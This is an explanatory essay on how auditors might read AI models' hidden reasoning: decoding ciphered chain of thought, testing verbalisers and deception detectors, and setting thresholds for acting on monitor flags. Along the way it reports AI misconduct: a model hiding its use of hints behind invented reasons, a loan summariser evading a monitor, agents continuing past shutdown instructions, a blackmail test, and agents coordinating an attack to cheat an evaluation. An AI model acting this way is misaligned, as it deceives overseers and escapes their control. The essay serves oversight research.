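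The 50 test questions each asked for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. For example, to find the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its encoded reasoning included the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%.

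Fang and Marks translated the activations with the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Jacobian lens that converts a middle layer's activation directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. For each encoded word, they measured the probability the lens gave its English equivalent. This probability was highest in the middle to late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80. The model apparently represents the English word first and turns it into cipher in the last layers.

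The lens produces a broken list of words, such as "so figure out capital city state". Fang and Marks dropped repeated words, had a small language model rewrite the list as a readable paragraph, and had a larger one grade the paragraph from 0 to 10 for similarity to the real reasoning. Paragraphs from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 hardly helped, but keeping only the words the lens rated as likely helped a good deal. As a baseline, they also graded pairs of transcripts from different questions. The baseline is needed because all 50 questions are so alike that even unrelated transcripts will have a lot in common.

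Some errors came from the rewriting. One question was about the US secretary of state in 2009, and the model's encoded reasoning named Hillary Clinton. The rewritten paragraph began with Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush. The lens had produced the fragment "Cond" several times, so the model may have briefly considered Rice, who held the office until that January. If it did, the grader would have counted a correct reading as a mistake, because it compared the paragraph only with what the model wrote. But nothing in the lens's list referred to Bush, so the rewriting model must have added him. It also added Sally Ride's birth year, 1951, which is correct but appears nowhere in the reasoning.

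Fang and Marks call their method unsupervised, but they chose layers 40 and 58 after seeing how well each layer matched the answers. An auditor without the key could not choose layers that way, and the Friedmans objected to this kind of free choice in readings of Shakespeare. She might still find a good layer by looking for one that yields recognisable English, if the hidden reasoning is close to English.

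Fang and Marks warn that their test case may not be representative. They made small adjustments to a model that already reasoned in English, using translations of its own reasoning, so much of the English may have survived in its activations. An encoding that arises during reinforcement learning could be more complex, with both text and activations further from English. ROT-13 is also an especially simple cipher. *All Code, No Thought*, which tested up to 10 models on each of 28 ciphers, found that accuracy on maths problems can drop significantly when models reason in cipher.

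### Planted secrets and known intermediate steps

A model can also conceal its reasoning by giving a false account of it in plain English. In *Believe it or Not: Mechanistic Interpretability of Learned Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing other reasons for its answers. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned a hint. The gap shows that it used the hints, so researchers can check a reading of its activations on that point.

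Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, because training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its activations, even when it reads unrelated text. Researchers can measure how this training changes the activations on the first few words of random text. If they add that difference back to the model's activations, the model will write text resembling the training data. A secret learned over long and varied training might leave no such trace.

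Some tasks determine which intermediate results a model should compute, so researchers can test a reading without planting anything in the model. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a model that reasons in six latent vectors before it answers. They gave it three-step maths problems, whose two intermediate results are known in advance, and found these results in the third and fifth vectors. The logit lens revealed them only imperfectly, so the researchers also swapped activations to confirm what the vectors stored. This is encouraging for latent reasoning, but few tasks determine a model's intermediate thoughts so completely. A model's suspicion that it is being tested, for example, could take many forms, so researchers wouldn't know exactly what to look for.

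The number of planted cases also limits what success can show. If a method recovers all 20 planted secrets, we can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of secrets of that kind, and the test gives no such bound for other kinds.

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the people's emotions. The scanner measures so many places that some will fit any pattern by chance. An analyst who checks 10,000 of them and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm at each should expect about ten false alarms when there is no brain activity to find.

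*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar failures in tools for reading neural networks. It recommends running each tool on networks that cannot contain what the tool is supposed to find, such as copies of the real network with random weights. If an experimenter tries *B* random copies, then

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (*B* + 1)

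Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the real network and at least as accurate on 3 of 100 random copies. Then *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04, so a probe rarely does this well on a random network. Twenty copies are enough to get *p* below the usual threshold of 0.05 if the probe is less accurate on all of them than on the real network.

The paper applied this test to three probes, using 100 random copies for each.

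| What the probe predicts | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Better at every layer | Not clearly better at any layer |
| A word's part of speech | Better | Clearly better only in the middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Much better, even before the first layer | Clearly better by the final layers |

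The first two probes read BERT, an early language model from Google, and the third read a small Pythia model. The film reviews show why beating chance isn't enough. A random network changes how a review is encoded without erasing its content. It turns the word "awful" from one list of numbers into another, and a probe can learn to recognise the second list. BERT's activations contain information about whether a review is positive, but the probe's success does not show that BERT computed this.

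In the test with place names, the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it first assigns to each word. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% was still recoverable after the last random layer. We should measure what the later layers have learned by how much they add to this baseline.

A probe for evaluation awareness needs the same control. If an auditor trains one on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, it may work just as well on a network with random weights, because benchmarks have distinctive formats. The probe's accuracy would then be no evidence that the real model is aware of being tested, though the model might still be aware. Auditors can also shuffle the labels to see how well a probe does by memorising its examples, and test a partly trained network to see when an ability appeared.

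### What the verbaliser already knows

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can give a good answer without using the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) looked for privileged information, which the verbaliser could get only from inside the target model. They tested two methods that predate natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a prompt, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage.

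Earlier researchers had tested verbalisers such as LIT and Patchscopes by asking, for example, which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that saw only the original text and no activations. When the target was a Llama model, the text-only model and LIT were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. For a Ministral model, the figures were 68% for the text-only model, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. They also trained a model to rebuild the original text from the activations. Another model could answer from the rebuilt text about as well as LIT on most tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

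Li and colleagues wanted to find out whose knowledge the verbalisers were reporting, so they invented people with home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained a Llama model on biographies of these people. The verbalisers were never given the biographies. The results below are for the question about a person's country.

| Invented facts | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| The country suits the person's name | 72% | 36% |
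| The same facts, shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up names and made-up countries | 0% | 0% |

LIT's success in the first row could have come from reading the target's knowledge or from guessing based on the names. When the countries no longer suited the names, LIT almost always failed. Given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, it gave the original facts more often than the shuffled ones, so it was reporting what the names suggested.

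They then reversed the arrangement, training the verbaliser but not the target on the made-up facts. A faithful verbaliser would have found none of these facts in the target's activations. Averaged over six attributes, LIT gave the made-up fact 27% of the time, compared with 24% when both models had been trained on the facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing explains part of both figures, but training the target on the facts made no clear difference.

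These experiments are better evidence that verbalisers invent answers than that they miss available ones. A simple probe trained on the target's activations averaged about 25%, so the activations may have contained little information about the invented people. In that case, the verbaliser should have given no answer instead of a wrong one. Li and colleagues also used fairly small models, and newer methods may do better. For example, Anthropic's autoencoder mentioned Russian before anything in the conversation suggested it.

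The same design could test claims about evaluation awareness. An auditor could train one copy of a model to treat some harmless phrase as a sign that it is being tested, leave another copy alone, and give both the same prompt containing that phrase. If a verbaliser given no information about this training reports suspicion only in the first copy, the difference must come from the activations. If it reports suspicion in both, it may only be responding to how suspicious the prompt looks.

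### The shuffling test

Researchers who translate animal calls can't train an animal to hold a known secret, so they need a test that works without known answers. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes one that uses only the translation. The software splits a conversation into turns and translates each turn separately. A judge, which can be a language model, then sees the translated turns in their true order and in a shuffled order, without being told which is which, and picks the order that makes more sense. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the judge picks the true order, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

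Suppose a translator turns three whale calls into these sentences, adapted from an example in the paper:

- A: "Let's dive soon."
- B: "We surfaced only ten breaths ago."
- C: "It was fifty."

There are five other orders. In ACB, CAB and CBA, "It was fifty" comes before the claim it corrects. BAC separates the correction from the claim. But BCA makes good sense, since the second whale could mention the ten breaths, hear the correction and then suggest a dive. If the judge prefers BCA to the true order and rejects the other four, the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

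A translator that invents each sentence independently should score about 0.5, because its sentences don't follow from one another. A perfect translator can also score 0.5 if the animals say little. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that keep telling one another where they are, a conversation that would make equal sense in almost any order. A low score therefore may not show that a translator is bad, though a high score is still informative.

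The test needs a good judge, and until recently there were no cheap ones. Given six paragraphs from an English Wikipedia article, GPT-3.5 picked the true order over a shuffled one 61% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 96% of the time. Paradise and colleagues then had 15 language models translate Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little available text, such as Santali and Tulu, and compared the shuffling scores with scores based on the English versions of the articles. The correlation was only 0.54 for single articles, but it rose to 0.96 when they averaged each model's scores. In ten artificial languages that GPT-5 had designed to be unlike human ones, the corresponding figure was 0.78. The test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at confirming that a single translation is right.

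A translator that invents fluent stories could pass in several ways. It could always translate "dive" as "climb" and "surfaced" as "landed", which would turn the whales into birds. The conversation would make just as much sense, and the score would still be 0.8. Paradise and colleagues note that if each segment began with an increasing number, a translator could get a perfect score by translating only the numbers.

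Activations make this second kind of cheating easier because they may reveal roughly how far the text has got. A verbaliser that picked up only this could write "Let me start with the question" for early activations and "So the answer is" for late ones. Its output would make far more sense in the true order, even though it contained no information about the content. An auditor could compare the verbaliser with a control translator that is given only each segment's position, and count only the improvement over that control. The test is safer on encoded text, which she can cut into segments and translate one at a time.

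A researcher who uses a test to judge a translator should not also train the translator to do well on it. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained directly to tell original texts from shuffled ones reached 97.8% accuracy, but argued that models trained this way exploit weaknesses in the test. They recommend using it only on models that have not been trained for it. Paradise and colleagues suggest that their test could help train translators, but researchers would then need a different test to judge the trained translator.

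### Labels for deception

To test a deception detector, researchers need conversations in which a model deceived someone and others in which it was honest, so they can see whether the detector tells them apart. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To label a conversation this way, a researcher must already have decided what the model believes and is trying to achieve, so the test requires some theory of belief.

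Smith and colleagues compare several kinds of deception. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play, is harder to classify, because it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence that it isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

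Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They know they planted the wrong answers, but not whether they also planted a wish to mislead Alice. A reflex, like an opossum's playing dead, seems more likely. Planting a behavior therefore gives researchers ground truth about what the model says and when, but not about why.

Another model learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy that made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was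 so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

Other cases are unclear because the prompt tells the model to play a deceptive character or changes what it believes. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new context may have changed its beliefs.

Bad labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose researchers label 100 conversations as deceptive, but in 60 of them the model was only playing a role. A detector that responds only to role-play will flag 60, while one that responds only to real deception will flag 40.

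Testing for lies instead of deception would remove the need to identify a goal, but it would still require knowing what the model believes, because a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Smith and colleagues think labels based on the chain of thought are sound for 2025 models but may not be for later ones. GPT-6 Astra's tendency to leave out incriminating information suggests this worry was reasonable.

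Researchers can test a reading without circularity if the labels and the detector rely on different evidence. They could label conversations by changing what the user already knows and seeing whether the model adjusts its story, then use those labels to test a detector that reads only activations. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the model's situation in much this way. They think such labels will be difficult to get at best, and that at worst there may be no fact about what current models believe and want that would determine the labels.

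### Ranking the tests

A reading can support the claim that a system carries some information, that it uses the information, or that it believes something. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Reconstruction scores would be weaker evidence than any of them, since an autoencoder that started from false statements scored almost as well as a normal one.

| Test | Strongest claim it can support | What could still pass |
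|---|---|---|
| Shuffling translated segments | The source carries information about how its parts are connected | A consistent mistranslation |
| Comparing with random networks | Training added to the information | Information that the model never uses |
| Comparing with a reader that sees only the prompt | The reading contains information from the activations | Information that the model never uses |
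| Recovering planted content | The method can find information of that kind, and its use if behaviour depends on it | A method that finds only conspicuous plants |
| Editing the state that the reading describes | The model uses the information | A habit, or a claim that the model accepts only for the moment |
| Changing the evidence, the goal and the stakes | The model has the belief | A rival reading that differs only in untested situations |

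The first four tests mostly help an auditor decide whether to trust a method. To show that a model uses what the method found, she usually has to edit the model's internals, and an edit that changes the output is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two parts each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Switching off one part changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. Forcing one part to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which shows that the part matters. Similarly, a model might refuse a request both because it suspects a test and because the request is illegal. Removing the suspicion would not change its answer, even though the suspicion alone would have been enough for it to refuse. An auditor could instead add the suspicion while the model reads a legal request and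 see whether it now refuses.

Only the last test bears directly on belief, because it can distinguish a belief from a habit or a claim accepted for the moment. The test does not require access to activations. If an auditor also has a reading that passed the earlier tests, however, they can check whether the state the reading describes changes with the evidence and stays the same when only the stakes change. A deception detector has no fixed place in the ranking, because the claims it supports can be no stronger than the labels researchers use to test it allow.

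## The costs of reading too little and too much

An auditor often has to decide what to do about a model before she can vary its evidence, goals and stakes enough to establish what it believes. Suppose a monitor has flagged a transcript as possible evidence of a plan, and the developer intends to release the model next week. She may ascribe a plan the model doesn't have if she acts on the flag, or miss a real one if she waits for better evidence. How sure she needs to be before acting depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

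### Clever Hans and the signing apes

In 1904 crowds in Berlin gathered to watch a horse called Clever Hans answer sums by stamping his hoof. Hans could also answer strangers when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, so von Osten was not cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, and Hans nearly always got them wrong. Hans had been watching for small movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. The crowds had credited him with arithmetic he couldn't do, but anyone who then dismissed him as stupid would have missed how closely he attended to people.

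Researchers made similar mistakes with apes in the 1960s and 1970s, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons from a Chimp*. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe at home and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought she had invented a name for it. But the researchers had not calculated how often such a combination would occur by chance. If a sympathetic observer would find one in 200 random pairs of signs apt, a chimp who made 10,000 random pairs would produce about 50 such anecdotes by chance.

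Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimp, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimps. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. Nim's most famous sentence was 16 signs long but used only five different ones, for "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". He had probably learned to keep signing until somebody gave him the orange. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the field.

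### The parallel with research on scheming

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on AI scheming has repeated these errors. A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself.

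Many of the studies also lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did so. This shows that models follow instructions, which is less alarming than a tendency to hide their abilities. In another, researchers told models to solve a series of maths problems and to shut down partway through, and some models kept going. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, and that this would not worry anyone. They accept some of the evidence, such as a study in which researchers asked OpenAI's o3 to beat a strong chess program and it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But that study also counted unexpected moves as hacking, and some of those may just have been bad moves.

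They make a similar objection to claims that models know when they are being tested. A model may be able to tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations without knowing that it is being tested itself, just as an image classifier can tell indoor photos from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Anthropic's later blackmail experiment partly answers this objection, because it suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its recognition of a test as well as reporting it.

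For auditors, the comparison with apes is limited because a model's actions can cause harm whatever its motives. Nim's trainers were only disappointed when his sentences turned out to be empty. But if a model with access to email sends a blackmail threat, the victim receives it whether the model was scheming, following instructions badly or playing a villain. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to actors, whose conduct on stage tells us little about how they behave at home. That is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one scenario, but an agent may use real tools the same way it uses simulated ones.

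### Two supposed secret languages

In June 2017, Facebook researchers published work on software agents that learned to negotiate over a set of items. SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts how news stories misreported it. When two agents trained against each other with no reward for writing good English, their messages degenerated into repetitive strings that worked well enough for bargaining. The researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could talk to people. News stories then claimed that Facebook had shut down an AI in fear because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, worked hard to correct these reports. He explained that repeating "the" five times, for example, might be a way of asking for five copies of an item.

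A similar story appeared in September 2026, about simulated towns run by Emergence AI, a New York company. The company's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes a platform on which agents share an environment for weeks, so that researchers can see habits and social effects that short tests would miss. The second run placed 80 agents in eight worlds for 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture.

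| Claim about the agents | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Reviewers could not follow many of their messages | Observed: about 55% for Gemini agents, 50% for OpenAI's, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek in the first days |
| They repeated new expressions | Observed: "cold read" appeared 1,472 times in the mixed world |
| "Cold read" meant a check by someone with no stake in the result | Inferred from how they used it, and plausible |
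| They had invented a language | Inferred, and doubtful, since the reported phrases give new senses to English words |
| They meant to keep humans out | Inferred, with no direct evidence from the messages' obscurity |

El País ran the story under the headline *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026). Euronews called the language secret in its headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), but its summary refers only to shorthand and new word meanings. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The phrase baffles outsiders, as a family's private jokes do, but it becomes fairly clear once they learn that "cold hands" were independent reviewers.

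Emergence's researchers did report that the agents tried to hide their activities after the company introduced unusual events, such as phishing attacks, according to *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a summary of a Bloomberg report on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. But agents can hide what they do without using slang. Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied how groups settle on shared words for twenty years, writes in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that Emergence's study has shown neither a whole new language nor deliberate hiding of conversations. Emergence also ran each world only once, and by late September it had not released the full transcripts that outsiders would need to check the claims about language.

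Other experiments suggest more ordinary reasons for obscure messages. *GlossoGen* (2026) gave groups of agents either 2,000 or 150 seconds to complete a joint task. With more time, the agents stayed close to English. Under the shorter limit, groups that could hold a discussion after each round sometimes succeeded by developing codes that most people would struggle to read, although even these groups usually failed. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracked names that agents coined in about 2.6 million messages. Few names caught on, and in simulated towns and on a social network, agents adopted shorter names more often. These findings fit a wish to save effort at least as well as a wish to exclude people.

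### What a developer misses by ascribing nothing

After so many false alarms, a developer might decide not to attribute goals or beliefs to agents until someone has fully decoded their messages. This would have been a poor policy during some of OpenAI's evaluations in 2026, when agents discovered a shared message board. Baronchelli describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents had developed rules for sharing files and addressing one another. Words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to control what other agents did. The agents used the board to organise several projects, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, hoping to cheat an evaluation.

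Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful. An overseer could have seen a shared goal without decoding every convention, by watching whether agents changed course after a "VETO" or found another route when someone blocked the first. Baronchelli stresses that the conventions did not cause the attack, so a ban on odd vocabulary might not have prevented it.

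An overseer can sometimes learn from new words before she knows what they mean. In the larger study of agents' names, the names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. Agents in one town also coined a burst of new names after trying to write outside their simulation. Counting new names could help an overseer decide where to look, although one burst in one town is weak evidence that this would work elsewhere.

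A developer who refused on principle to consider that Sonnet 4.5 might suspect it was being tested would have taken its clean record in the original blackmail test as better evidence of good conduct than it was. Thompson made a similar mistake when he refused to read Maya signs as sounds.

Even avoiding the word "belief" can get in the way of discussing a study's results. In the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica imagines a speaker presenting a study of how language models make medical decisions. The audience objects to "beliefs", so the speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability vectors". By the time she gets to "states", her time is up and nobody has heard the results. A reader objected in the comments that "belief" encourages people to think of a model as a person. That is a real danger with a general audience,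 but the speaker could reduce it by saying at the start what she would count as a belief.

### Morgan's canon and anthropodenial

Psychologists who study animals have long argued about which error to guard against. In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. His dog Tony could let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through one gap in the railings after another until he happened to lift the latch. A passer-by who hadn't seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

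Morgan later added that the canon allows an explanation that appeals to a higher mental faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty. This makes the canon much more reasonable than its reputation suggests. An auditor applying it to a model would not infer a plan from one suspicious sentence, but could consider a plan as an explanation if other tests had shown that the model can plan.

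The Dutch primatologist Frans de Waal thought that many scientists had gone too far the other way. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for rejecting in advance the idea that animals share traits with us. A chimp called Georgia used to fill her mouth with water when visitors approached, mingle innocently with the other chimps and then spray the visitors. Humans and chimps have a recent common ancestor, so when they act alike in similar circumstances, de Waal thought the simpler explanation was that similar mental processes cause the behaviour. Otherwise, evolution would have had to produce the same behaviour in two different ways.

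Both arguments appeal to simplicity, and neither carries over easily to language models. Morgan's canon assumes that we can rank faculties from lower to higher, but summarising Kant may be easier for a model than counting the letters in a word. De Waal's argument assumes common descent, which models do not share with us. They do inherit a great deal from human writing, but they might therefore write humanlike sentences by imitating it, an explanation that does not apply to Georgia's practical jokes.

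Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that we can misjudge language models by seeing human traits in them too readily or by treating human performance as the only standard. One such mistake is to overlook conditions that keep a model from performing as well as it can. For example, in early tests, models did worse than people on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher gave large models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

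A second mistake is to dismiss a model's ability because the model uses an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. Some methods still deserve little credit. GPT-2's trick of discarding repeated names would fail on slightly different sentences, and a human who used it would deserve no more credit than GPT-2. An auditor can therefore judge an unfamiliar method by how widely it works, without comparing it to human methods.

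### How often a flag is right

To decide what to do with a particular warning, an auditor needs to know how common her target is, and how often her method raises false alarms and misses real cases. A rule such as Morgan's canon doesn't provide this information.

Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a hidden plan, and a verbaliser or other reader catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 that contain plans and 495 of the 9,900 that don't, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. The reader is still useful, because a flag raises the probability of a plan from 1% to about 15%, and only about one in a thousand of the unflagged transcripts contains one.

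| Share of transcripts with a hidden plan | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that an unflagged transcript has a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |

Nobody knows which row applies to current models. The 90% and 5% figures would also be hard to establish, since researchers struggle to label deception with confidence. An auditor who reports a single probability for a flag should therefore say what share of transcripts she assumed to be deceptive.

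A second reader can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, a second flag on the same transcript would raise the probability of a plan from 15% to about 77%. But if the second reader learned from the same guesses as the first, it might repeat half of the first one's false alarms, and its flag would then raise the probability to only about 25%.

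### When to act on a flag

Let *p* be the probability that a transcript contains a hidden plan. Let *C*_over be the cost of acting when there is no plan, and *C*_under the extra cost of failing to act when there is one. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*_over, and the expected cost of not acting is *p* × *C*_under. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*_over / (*C*_over + *C*_under)

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 5%, compared with 50% if the two are equally bad. A single flag indicating a 15% chance of scheming is therefore enough for an auditor to read the transcript closely if a miss is twenty times as bad, but not enough for her to assert that the model is scheming.

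*C*_under should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If a closer look would prevent half of the harm, a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold rises to about 9%. The auditor also has to be able to act on all the flags above her threshold. A company with a million transcripts a day would get about 58,500 flags, and if its staff can read only 1,000, they also need to rank the flags.

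### Inductive risk

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how strong the evidence for a hypothesis needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. We should want better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

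One objection is that belief should depend only on evidence. The harm a hidden plan would do has no bearing on whether a model has one, and an auditor who became more confident of a plan because the harm would be terrible would be reasoning badly. Richard Jeffrey, whose decision theory Davidson and Lewis found appealing, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. On this view, the auditor should report a 15% probability to everyone, and those who arrange reviews and those who write press releases can apply their own thresholds.

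This seems right but incomplete. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability must accept that it is the correct one. To arrive at 15%, the auditor had to accept that the reader's false alarm rate was 5%. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas showed how such judgements also enter the data. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer would make dioxin look more dangerous than not counting them.

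Graders of a verbaliser's descriptions can also read too little or too much into them. If a description reads "this feels artificial", a grader could count it as suspicion of a test or as a remark about style. Douglas argues that the consequences of a mistake can influence how much evidence we demand but cannot replace evidence. Graders can follow her by making their choices explicit. If 20 descriptions in 1,000 clearly mention a test and another 40 might, they can report a range of 2% to 6%. A safety team and a newspaper can then use different ends of the range for different purposes without disagreeing about what the descriptions contain.

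### Review, release, accusation and welfare

The costs in this table are only illustrations, but they show how far apart the thresholds for different uses can be.

| Use | Cost of over-reading | Cost of under-reading | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a flagged transcript closely | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Delaying a release or restricting the model | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Publicly accusing the model of scheming | 9 | 1 | 90% |
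| Taking a cheap precaution for its welfare | 1 | 99 | 1% |

A review requires the least evidence about a system's plans because an unnecessary review takes little more than staff time. Reviewers can also gather better evidence, for example by rerunning the task with different stakes, before anyone has to make a more serious decision.

A decision about release concerns the model as a whole, so the total number of flags matters more than any one of them. A model with no hidden plans should produce about 500 flags in 10,000 transcripts, and one with plans in 1% of them should produce about 585. If the transcripts are independent, chance would usually shift the first figure by only about 22 either way, so 585 flags would be strong evidence of a problem even though most of them would be false alarms. But this depends on knowing the false alarm rate exactly, because if it were 6% instead of 5%,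 a model with no hidden plans would produce about 600 flags.

A developer bears the losses from a delay, but much of the harm from a hidden plan may fall on other people. A developer that counts only its own losses will require too much evidence before delaying. That is a reason for someone outside the company to have a say in how much evidence is enough, and for the developer to limit a suspect model's permissions while it is unclear whether the model has such a plan.

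A public accusation needs much stronger evidence, since it is hard to take back and repeated false alarms make people less likely to believe a true one. Even two independent flags, at 77%, would fall short of 90%. A developer can still publish the number of flags and the expected share of false alarms, just as Emergence's reviewers could report that they couldn't follow half of some agents' messages and leave open why the agents wrote them. If the developer withheld those figures until it could prove scheming, outsiders couldn't judge the risk for themselves.

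Evidence about hidden plans is less useful for questions of welfare. A system might have plans without being able to suffer, or the reverse, so an auditor can't reuse her 15%. Under-reading can do great harm here. Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. A low threshold makes sense for precautions with little downside, such as Anthropic's 2025 decision to let some Claude models end abusive conversations. Anthropic made that decision while highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status.

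A precaution needs stronger evidence when it could do more harm. If concern for a model's welfare led a developer not to retrain or switch off a dangerous system, reading too much into its encodings could lead to human deaths. A 5% chance that a model can suffer might justify letting it end an abusive conversation, but it would be a much weaker reason to keep a dangerous model running.
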